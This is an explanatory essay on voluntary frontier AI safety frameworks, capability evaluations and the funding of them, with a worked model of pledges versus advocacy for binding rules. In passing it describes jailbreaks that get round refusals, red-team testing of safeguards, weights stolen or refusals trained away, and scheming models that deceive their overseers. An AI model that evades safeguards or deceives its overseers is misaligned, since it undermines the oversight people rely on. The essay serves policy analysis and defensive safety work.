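# Funding voluntary AI safety commitments and model evaluations: the case, the objections and the alternatives

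## The pledges, the tests and who pays for them

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Since 2023, many of these companies have made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. The most complete are in safety frameworks, companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or people losing control of an AI system. To tell when to act on these policies, companies rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what users can make it do despite its safeguards.

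Donors, governments and AI companies pay for the pledges and tests. Defenders usually argue that this work reduces some risk now and helps prepare for legislation while direct regulation lacks political support. Direct regulation here means rules that bind or slow developers immediately, without waiting for a test result to trigger them. Critics worry mainly about displacement, meaning that weaker measures may take support, money or staff away from stronger ones.

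### How an if-then commitment works

Companies build their frameworks from if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protection Y in place, or delay". Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he worked through an example that he invented for clarity, though it overlaps with what several companies had already published.

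The danger in his example is that an AI model could take the place of a human expert who advises on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have access to such an expert, so a model that gave the same help to anyone who asked would greatly increase the number of people able to make and release such a weapon.

The company first sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. (Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire".) Here the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person, in conversation, so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. Below that level the company only has to run the tests. This is much of the idea's appeal, because people can agree on the same promise whether they expect such models next year or never.

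Testing for the threshold is hard. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to recruit reasonably talented people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment, textbooks and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and see whether they do better than a group without the model. A company could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. Or it could have a human expert play the part of a future model, answering volunteers over a chat channel, and then turn the transcripts into short questions for scoring real models. Most testers in 2024 simply asked the model questions about biology and chemistry and compared its answers with people's.

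A poor score on an easy test is much more informative than a good one, because a model that cannot answer the questions would probably make a bad weapons adviser. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, complained about this in an early 2025 call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*. It said the field needed tests that could rule serious risks in as well as out. A developer whose model does well on the easy tests cannot show either that the risk is low or that it is high.

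Test results can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may look weak because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, so a serious evaluation needs skilled people with time to draw out its best performance (called "elicitation"). It may look strong because it memorised similar tasks in training. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the company acts when results suggest the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

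Once the company does have to act, it needs two kinds of protection. It may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals away, so neither protection is enough alone. To check the release protections, a company can appoint a red team to try to break them, and treat them as sufficient only if the team fails.

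In Karnofsky's version, if the protections are not ready, the company should not deploy the model or even store it until they are. In practice, it would probably have to pause further development as soon as it saw warning signs.

Real thresholds are worded much like the invented one. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI systems, collected wording from twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for models with "Critical" capability, whether or not it plans to release them.

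METR also counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements:

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment protections | Measures against misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How and when it will revise the policy | 12 |
| Weight security | Measures against theft of the model | 11 |
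| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new protections | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Halting deployment | When it would hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |

Not every framework contains Karnofsky's whole chain, from threshold to pause. Amazon and xAI describe when they would hold back a release but not when they would stop development. Cohere, a Canadian company, has a framework that deals with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, but it has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything. Some frameworks that promise a pause have also contained an escape clause, which lets the company relax a commitment if competitors do not follow similar rules.

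### From the White House to twelve frameworks

The earliest pledges were looser than this. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford groups them with the later Seoul pledges as examples of governments setting broad safety goals without a legal mandate.

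If-then commitments followed in September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, published a paper proposing that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that month and still calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. By mid-2024, OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework.

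Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Four more companies signed later. Several companies only just met the deadline. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

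An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that November, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during the year, to at least twelve. METR counted twelve in December. The total was still twelve, including Anthropic, in March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

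Eight of the twenty signatories had not done what they promised in Seoul. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six with no framework, among them Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The gap remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, graded nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index recommended that Mistral publish a full framework, and recorded no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, the three leading Chinese developers it covered. Their lack of published frameworks matters for any argument that relies on companies matching one another's promises.

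The twelve frameworks also differ greatly in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded them and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best current practice of its peers on every point would score 54%.

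Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's later index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Four of them came out between February and May 2026, beginning with a rewrite that dropped the company's commitment to pause, and another has followed. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California and the European Union now require large developers to have policies of this kind.

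### Who runs the tests

Most evaluations begin inside the companies. A developer has full access to its own model, including versions not trained to refuse requests, and can test it during training as well as before release. The developer also has an interest in the result, which is the standard argument for outside testers.

METR is the best known of these. For most of its history it measured what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) can do, from small code edits to AI research. More recently, METR writes, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot Frontier Risk Report, with four of those companies taking part, on the danger from AI agents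 that developers use internally. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in studying whether a model will scheme, meaning deceive the people who oversee it to pursue some other goal.

Other organisations make tests but do not necessarily run them for companies before a release. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has worked with METR on tests for dangerous abilities.

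Governments also test models. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the UK AI Security Institute. The United States followed with its own institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes have tested models before release, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute also tests safeguards by trying to break them, and it maintains Inspect, free software that other testers can use to run their evaluations. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, buys some of its expertise from METR, which advises it on assessing the risk of losing control of an AI system.

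All these testers depend on access that a company can grant or refuse. Coefficient Giving warned in its 2025 call that outside evaluators already had limited time and access, and that the conflict between access and security would grow as companies protected their models more closely. It therefore offered part of its money for ways to check a model without handing it over, such as cryptographic proofs that a developer ran a given test on a given model.

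### Who pays

No public total exists for spending on safety pledges or model tests. Funders' published figures cover different years and often combine tests of dangerous abilities with other work. It helps to separate grants to evaluators, grants for drafting and promoting frameworks, and companies' own spending.

The clearest figure for evaluator funding comes from METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which announced in October that Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop and deploy tests for dangerous capabilities, would receive about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR. The Audacious Project is a collaborative funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation, and its grant was METR's first funding on an institutional scale. METR's other named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people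 at the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, but says it has many other supporters. Its contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models.

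Coefficient Giving is the central funder in the wider field. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has issued two calls for proposals on evaluations. The first, in November 2023, sought benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced the second, which offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant and closed on 1 April 2025. Neither announcement includes a total. Coefficient Giving cites LAB-Bench, on biological research, and Cybench, on computer security, among the benchmarks from the 2023 call that testers went on to use. The British and American institutes ran both on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. By the time of the second call, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of five LAB-Bench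 categories, so funders have to keep paying for harder benchmarks.

A funder can pay for tests without also paying for pledges. When a commenter on the announcement dismissed company frameworks as "safety-washing", the staff member who had posted it replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not determine how developers release and safeguard models in the long run. On this view, an evaluation has value even if every framework fails, because a government can use the result. But the same announcement cited if-then commitments as a prominent reason for wanting better tests, so the two purposes are hard to separate in the budget.

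Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI show why spending on evaluations is hard to total. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Three smaller grants since March 2025 bring the total to about $34.6 million. One of these, for $2.74 million, paid for a public tracker of data centres, and Epoch can spend general support on any of its work. It would therefore be wrong to count either all or none of the total as spending on evaluations.

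Coefficient Giving's overall accounts do not isolate spending on evaluations either. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and that its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. The $157 million covers technical safety research of every kind, and some work on evaluations qualified under a separate programme for AI governance.

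The governance programme also funds work on frameworks. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance included a heading, "frontier company policy", for practices that developers could adopt voluntarily or that a law could impose: model evaluations, if-then commitments, incident-reporting procedures and third-party audits. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The call closed on 25 January 2026, when Coefficient Giving shifted more staff time to seeking out gaps on its own initiative, though it expected its giving on AI governance to keep growing. It has not said how much went to company policy. Because the heading also covers work on binding rules, even a published figure would overstate what donors spend on voluntary pledges.

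Evaluators do some of the drafting. METR proposed the original idea, catalogues the results, has written two example frameworks for companies to adapt, and offers developers support. Donors who give to METR for its measurements also fund some of this work.

Companies help fund outside research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to independent researchers, began that October with a little over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. In 2024, Anthropic offered in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* to pay outsiders to build tests. The subjects included long tasks with many decisions and the practical laboratory knowledge that people normally learn only through apprenticeship.

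State funding began at about the same time and was larger. In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The money was meant to help the country build and adopt AI as well as to support safety, so it cannot be treated as a testing budget either.

Companies do not report what they spend on their own evaluation teams, but it may well exceed all the grants. The protections that a framework requires probably cost even more than the tests. Anthropic has written that its security, misuse-prevention and research teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard it had set for its next level of model. Supporters of pledges hope for this effect, in which a small grant for drafting a policy leads a company to spend far more of its own money on safety.

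## The case for funding the best option that is politically available

Many people who promoted voluntary commitments and model evaluations thought something else would work better. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, said in 2023 that if everyone shared his view of the risks, governments would jointly halt work on more capable AI until scientists could show how to proceed safely. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. Both still encouraged companies to adopt voluntary policies that year.

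Neither set out the reasoning as a list, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong, binding rules would reduce catastrophic risk more than voluntary measures can.
2. Such rules do not have enough political support to pass now.
3. Pledges and tests remove some of the risk in the meantime.
4. Paying for pledges and tests does not make strong rules less likely, and may make them more likely.
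5. Therefore pledges and tests deserve money.

The argument only shows that funding pledges is better than doing nothing. To justify funding pledges instead of a campaign for strong rules, a donor must also believe that the same money would achieve less in the campaign. Christiano said he had mostly advocated voluntary policies where the likely alternative seemed to be less action.

### What the premises rest on

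The strongest measure Christiano had in mind was a lasting, worldwide pause, enforced by governments, that also covered the production of some computing hardware. He thought even very good company policies would leave more risk than such a pause. Short of a pause, he thought governments that shared his view should already be demanding new protections before developers train larger models, or limiting how fast the computing power used in training can grow.

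Karnofsky was just as definite in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, because high assurance would require everyone to leave the race and follow the same rules. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that launched the idea, also states that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and are no substitute for regulation. METR reworded that passage a month after publication because readers worried that people would take it to mean the opposite.

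A law can be binding and still fall short of what these writers wanted. Karnofsky thought a US congressional moratorium on training runs above the current scale would probably do good. He guessed one based on executive orders would do harm if enforcement was patchy and the next administration was likely to overturn it. Christiano was unsure about a pause in Western countries alone, because it could drive development into laxer jurisdictions and because developers could later catch up quickly using hardware that had accumulated during the pause.

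The premise about political support rested partly on Karnofsky's doubt that a big coalition would form behind the pause he wanted. Some people found the dangers far-fetched. Others thought safety research would keep up, and that it needed more advanced models to study. Still others cared most about keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

Karnofsky returned to the politics in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal commentary on the new version of Anthropic's framework. He now thought that scaling policies had appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. The eminent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had spoken out about catastrophic risk a few months earlier, and a British summit and an American executive order soon followed. By February 2026 he saw very little interest in the kind of regulation he would consider sufficient.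 His earlier pessimism about regulation therefore looks better founded in hindsight than it did at the time, unless the pledges themselves contributed to the decline in interest.

Christiano and Karnofsky both believe that pledges reduce some of the risk, but in different ways. Christiano thought even the early policies made protections urgent and made a company more likely to pause if it could not put them in place quickly enough. Karnofsky's 2026 list of goals does not include such a pause, and he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a major part of the hope. He wanted pledges to act as a "forcing function", a public target that a company works hard to meet because missing it would be embarrassing. He also wanted them to build agreement about the risks and let companies test practices that a law could later require. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is therefore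 a serious loss on Christiano's account but a minor one on Karnofsky's.

Voluntary pledges could help legislation along by settling practical details first. Rules that depend on tests must specify which tests to run, how often, and what protection each result calls for. METR expected companies to work these details out faster than a legislature could, with outsiders criticising the results. Regulators could then start from working methods and hire people who had used them. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, since airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations before the American regulator built on them. He acknowledges that the comparison is weak in places, because aviation had decades to develop its standards and industries usually learn from accidents that society survives. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first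 dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody alive to pass new laws.

Christiano's support depended on this premise. He would have had "significant reservations" about scaling policies if he had thought they made regulation harder. But his evidence was thin. He did not claim to be a policy expert, and he relied on his own impression and on conversations with people who knew more.

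METR, Christiano and Karnofsky are also not independent of one another. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content of scaling policies and thanks Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on its 2026 framework. These ties do not make any premise false, but they matter for the two of the four premises that depend largely on someone's judgement of how much good company policies do.

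### Why the promises are conditional

Experts disagree widely about when AI might become dangerous, if it ever does. To illustrate this, Coefficient Giving cites a 2023 survey in which machine-learning experts' median date was 2048 for the full automation of all tasks and 2120 for the full automation of all occupations. A proposal that only makes sense on one timetable will lose the support of people who expect a different one.

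An if-then commitment can keep the support of both people who expect AI to be dangerous soon and people who doubt it. Karnofsky wrote in his Carnegie Endowment primer that the first group expects to get protections, while the second expects to pay for little beyond tests. The newsletter Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" in 2024, and Coefficient Giving attributes interest in it to much the same reason.

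Karnofsky hoped a wide range of people would agree that some conditions would justify a pause, and therefore that companies and governments should prepare for one. They could argue about the exact conditions later, and accepting one set would not rule out others. He expected this agreement to make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to achieve than a campaign for an immediate halt would.

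The compromise depends on accurate tests, however. METR claimed that development would stop when it should and continue when it safely could, provided the evaluations were "sufficiently accurate". If they are not, the two sides will disagree about whether the condition they agreed on has been met. Christiano thought clearer signs of dangerous abilities would probably come before a catastrophe. The compromise offers little to someone who thinks the first clear sign could be the catastrophe itself, because they have no reason to wait for a threshold.

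The appeal of conditional promises is not a reason to prefer voluntary ones either. Transformer described three ways to use them. Companies can make and keep the promises on their own, a law can require companies to write promises and keep them, as the Californian bill SB 1047 proposed, or governments can set the conditions themselves. The article favoured the second. It argued that without a law, companies under competitive pressure would ignore their promises, and that a law might come too late if legislation took another 24 months after a model crossed a threshold. It also argued that nobody yet knew enough to write particular thresholds into law. A donor who likes conditional promises could therefore fund the drafting of a statute just as consistently as the drafting of a company policy.

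### A floor or a fallback

Karnofsky hoped the pledges would help whether or not political will grew. If it became strong, legislators would treat what companies already did as a "floor" and demand more. If it stayed weak, company practices might be the best protection anyone could get. He made a similar point in 2023, when people worried that governments would copy scaling policies into law and stop there. If the public wanted far more than companies offered, he expected politicians to treat the industry's standards as a minimum. If it didn't, he thought including conditional pauses in those standards would be a major benefit.

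Funding the pledges appeals to donors because the money seems to do some good whether political will is strong or weak. But this assumes that the pledges don't affect political will. If a minister can cite company promises as proof that the government has acted, the pledges may help to keep political will weak. In that case, the donor will have paid for the fallback while making the floor less useful.

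The hope also assumes that companies' standards stay high enough to be a useful minimum. By 2026, Karnofsky put less weight on the idea that companies would make an ambitious regime more likely by endorsing it, and more on the idea that they would adopt many measures that do not slow them down, which laws could then require one by one. Anthropic's revised policy still includes recommendations for the whole industry, in case governments ask what would keep risks low, but presents them separately from the company's own plans. A legal minimum made up of measures that barely slow companies down would be much weaker than one that included a pause.

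The fallback rests on a belief that companies are easier to influence than governments. Karnofsky's main example comes from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Many campaigners at the time were trying to persuade individuals to go vegan, and he thought they were probably aiming for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy instead funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Once a few companies had agreed, others quickly followed, and he estimated adherence at about 50%, perhaps more. He considered this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme in terms of general impact, although it aimed only to improve the situation, not to resolve it.

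Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, doubted that AI companies would respond in the same way. He pointed out that xAI was still operating and hiring after an update led one of its models to identify itself as Hitler, even though the press had covered the episode. Karnofsky accepted that AI companies were bigger and probably more willing to ignore protests. He thought more of the work in AI would be inventing measures cheap enough for companies to accept, and that fairly mild pressure might then be enough.

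The comparison is also limited because a pledge to prevent help with biological weapons may achieve much less than a cage-free pledge if only half the companies keep it. Their suppliers' hens still benefit from a cage-free pledge, whereas a would-be attacker can go to a company that ignores the weapons pledge.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple algebra shows what a donor has to believe to justify funding voluntary measures. Let *p* be the chance that strong rules arrive in time if the donor does nothing, and *S* the catastrophic risk they would remove, in percentage points. Let *V* be the risk that voluntary measures remove if strong rules never come. Funding those measures may lower *p* by *d*, the displacement that critics fear. Spending the same money on advocacy would raise *p* by *e*.

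For simplicity, suppose that voluntary measures add nothing once strong rules are in force and achieve nothing without the donor's money. All the numbers below are invented. In this example, *S* is 10 points, *V* is 1 point, *p* is 5% and there is no displacement.

| Use of the money | Expected reduction in risk | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *pS* | 0.5 points |
| Voluntary measures | (*p* − *d*)*S* + (1 − *p* + *d*)*V* | 1.45 points |
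| Advocacy | (*p* + *e*)*S* | 0.5 points, plus 0.1 for every point of *e* |

Subtracting *pS* from the value of voluntary measures leaves (1 − *p*)*V* − *d*(*S* − *V*). The gain comes from the cases in which strong rules would not have arrived anyway. The loss comes from the cases in which they would have arrived but for the pledges, so that the world gets *V* where it could have had *S*. Funding voluntary measures therefore beats doing nothing when

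*d* < (1 − *p*)*V* / (*S* − *V*).

With no displacement, it beats advocacy when

(1 − *p*)*V* > *eS*.

In the example, the left-hand side of that second condition is 0.95 points. Advocacy does better only if it raises the chance of strong rules by more than 9.5 percentage points, from 5% to above 14.5%. If voluntary measures remove only 0.2 points of risk, the rise only has to exceed 1.9 percentage points.

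Here are the thresholds for these two values of *V*, at a low and a higher chance of strong rules:

| *p* | *V* | Voluntary measures beat doing nothing if *d* is below | Advocacy wins, with no displacement, if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 10.6 points | 9.5 points |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 30% | 1 point | 7.8 points | 7.0 points |
| 30% | 0.2 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

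In the top row, strong rules have only a 5% chance, which cannot fall by 10.6 points, so funding pledges beats doing nothing even if it eliminates that chance. The donor gives up a 5% chance of removing 10 points, worth half a point, and gains a full point. The same holds whenever *V* is larger than *pS*. Someone who thinks strong rules are very unlikely can therefore consistently disregard displacement, provided they also think voluntary measures do real good. At a 30% chance of strong rules, the same donor could lose up to three points, and displacement could easily outweigh the benefit.

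Displacement also makes advocacy look better, because the two effects add up. Suppose that *V* is 1 point, *p* is 5%, and pledges lower the chance of strong rules by 3 points. The net gain from voluntary measures falls from 0.95 to 0.68 points, and advocacy then wins if it raises the chance of strong rules by 6.8 points.

The simplifications leave out two arguments for voluntary measures, but neither changes the result much if those measures work well. First, tests would still be useful under strong rules, which is one reason Open Philanthropy described evaluations as "key inputs to AI governance". If tests added a full point to the benefit of strong rules, that would be worth only 0.05 points at a 5% chance of such rules. Second, pledges might make strong rules more likely, as their supporters hope. Raising that chance by one percentage point would add 0.09 points where *V* is 1, which is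 small compared with the existing benefit of 0.95. Where *V* is 0.2, it would add about 0.1 to a benefit of 0.19, so this effect matters most to people who think pledges do little by themselves.

### Which disagreements change the answer

The total risk of catastrophe matters little here because both conditions depend on *V* only as a share of *S*. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% get the same answer if they agree on what fraction of it each kind of measure would remove. Karnofsky's range in 2023 was that wide for the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, assuming such AI arrived fairly soon.

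Estimates of how much good strong rules would do vary widely. Christiano suggested that very good scaling policies could cut risk tenfold. When a commenter challenged him in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he replied that he was "absolutely imagining" international coordination to regulate AI, so his figure is an estimate of *S* rather than *V*. The commenter had estimated that risk would fall by a factor of about 1.15, and raised this to about 1.25 during the exchange.

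The two mainly disagreed about how hard it is to make a very capable AI system safe. The commenter thought even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, which might be far too short. Christiano thought good policies would force a much longer pause if the problem proved very difficult. He argued that standards only had to flag more than 90% of unsafe systems, not classify every system correctly. He also thought that once leading developers had paused because of serious danger, anyone who claimed to have solved the problem would face extreme scrutiny.

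If the starting risk is 20%, an invented figure, strong rules would remove 18 percentage points on Christiano's estimate of a tenfold cut and 4 on the commenter's estimate of a 1.25-fold cut. If *V* stays at 1 point and *p* at 5%, advocacy has to raise the chance of strong rules by 5.3 points on Christiano's estimate and by almost 24 on the commenter's. Confidence that strong rules would greatly reduce risk therefore favours campaigning for them, even though Christiano used his estimate to support scaling policies. The gap between the two thresholds may be smaller in practice, because a person who thinks the technical problem is so hard that a treaty would achieve little probably thinks a company policy would achieve even less. If the estimated benefits of both shrink in proportion, the threshold stays the same.

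Advocacy could also produce the wrong law. Because *e* covers only rules that remove the full amount *S*, a campaign that ends in a short-lived executive order or a pause in one region might earn little credit, or do harm. Advocates therefore have to say what they expect to pass, as well as how much more likely they can make it. Their opponents similarly have to say what company policies they expect, since a weak policy should not be assigned the *V* of a good one.

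Large funders may also not face the choice in the example. Coefficient Giving invited proposals on company policy, government policy, law and international governance in the same call. It has also made large grants for testing, and its first call for AI agent benchmarks closed in July 2024 after it had funded $25 million of work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, and a shortage of people who can find and judge grants.

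If money is plentiful, a funder can pay for both pledges and advocacy, so pledges should be compared with doing nothing, and the main worry is displacement. But staff and political attention can still be scarce. A skilled policy specialist who spends a year on company frameworks cannot spend it on legislation, and *e* should then measure what that person's year would otherwise have achieved.

### Whether small reductions in risk count

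Every calculation above assumes that removing one point of risk is possible and worthwhile. Karnofsky thinks it is, and writes that his goal is to reduce risk "on the margin". He rejects what he calls a "logistic success curve", on which disaster is almost certain unless people adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for.

On a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, the chance of success hardly moves while effort is low, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each extra unit of safety effort triples the odds of success. Starting from a 50% chance, one unit raises it to 75%. Starting from 0.1%, one unit raises it to only 0.3%, although six units would raise it to about 42%. People who believe the world is near the bottom of such a curve will think modest pledges achieve almost nothing,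 however well companies keep them.

The commenter who disputed Christiano's estimate argued that outcomes may depend mostly on how difficult the technical problem is, and that the effort needed to solve it is unlikely to fall within the range people would make in fairly normal circumstances. If so, a slightly better effort would probably not change the outcome, because the problem would either be solved anyway or be too hard to solve even with the extra effort. The commenter first guessed that even a thousandfold increase in effort would remove no more than about 5% of the risk, and later thought about 20% was more reasonable. Christiano strongly disagreed that so much effort, together with a pause of many years, would achieve so little.

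In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky asked how a company could fail to make the world safer if it reduced an AI's incentives to scheme, monitored it more closely and learned more about its behaviour. Wiblin answered that the outcome might depend on the worst of the leading AI systems. The most reckless company might pull ahead, and its AI might be too powerful for the others to restrain. Someone who wants help with a biological attack could look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

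Karnofsky conceded that much of this holds if only one company improves. He hopes that companies will "export" safety measures by making them cheap enough for other leading companies to adopt. If the most successful companies then have the better-protected systems and control most of the resources, he expects them to contain the bad systems more often than not. He pointed out that police follow more rules than criminals do, yet most societies keep reasonable order. He also thinks that fairly simple measures might make AI systems of roughly human ability safe enough to work with for a while. A few months of that could yield millions of person-years of research on how to control later systems.

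His comparison with the police suits a slow contest in which well-protected systems have time to detect a dangerous one and respond, but not a biological attack, where one unprotected model may be enough, or a sudden leap by a reckless developer. Karnofsky called bioweapons a theoretical example of an attacker's advantage that had never occurred in practice, which is true but not very reassuring. So *V* may be sizeable for the risk that a leading company loses control of its AI, and close to zero for misuse that depends on the least careful developer with a capable model.

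If only drastic measures work, only the most demanding rules are worth campaigning for. On the invented curve, a law worth two units of effort would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is hardly better than a pledge. If the most demanding rules removed 42 percentage points of risk and voluntary measures removed 0.2, advocacy would be the better option even if it raised the rules' chance of passing by just under half a point from the same 5%. But rules that strict are also the hardest to pass, and a campaign may not be able to raise their chance by that much.

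## How a published pledge changes what a company does

A voluntary pledge reduces risk only if it makes a company do something it would not have done anyway. The most detailed evidence that this happens is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which Karnofsky describes the effects of Anthropic's old policy. He had just led the work of replacing that policy, so he had a reason to dwell on its faults. But he also credits it with real successes, and he describes pressures inside the company that no outsider could have seen.

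### From a public target to a working protection

The pressure from a published pledge starts with a public target that managers do not want to be seen missing. Karnofsky thinks this works even if everyone knows the company can rewrite its policy.

Staff also learn from the target what the company has decided. People in a large company disagree about which dangers are real, and most of them are busy with other work. If the leadership has publicly backed a goal, anyone whose work endangers it can expect colleagues to object and perhaps take the matter to senior managers. Karnofsky believes this shared knowledge gave the old policy most of its force.

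Somebody then has to notice when a decision in one department threatens the goal. At Anthropic this is the job of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who meets regularly with people from many departments. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, checks whether the policy has enough resources, and handles reports that staff have broken it. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it, which the board must approve. This gives one person a lot of influence over what counts as compliance, so staff can report suspected breaches to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer.

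Much of the work of protecting a model against jailbreaks is coordination. Engineers have to build filters into the company's products, make them cheap and fast enough to run all the time, and keep adjusting the products as the filters change. Other staff handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Outside companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms have to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy only some teams would have made this a priority, and that the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right.

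The last step is a public report. When Anthropic adopted its stronger protections in 2025, it wrote a long explanation, for its board and the public, of why it believed they met the standard it had set. Karnofsky worked on this report and found that writing it exposed weak points, because somebody had to collect information from all over the company. When people later proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the report's next update. Anthropic has since made it a general rule that if it describes a protection in a public risk report, it must keep to that description or disclose noteworthy departures from it.

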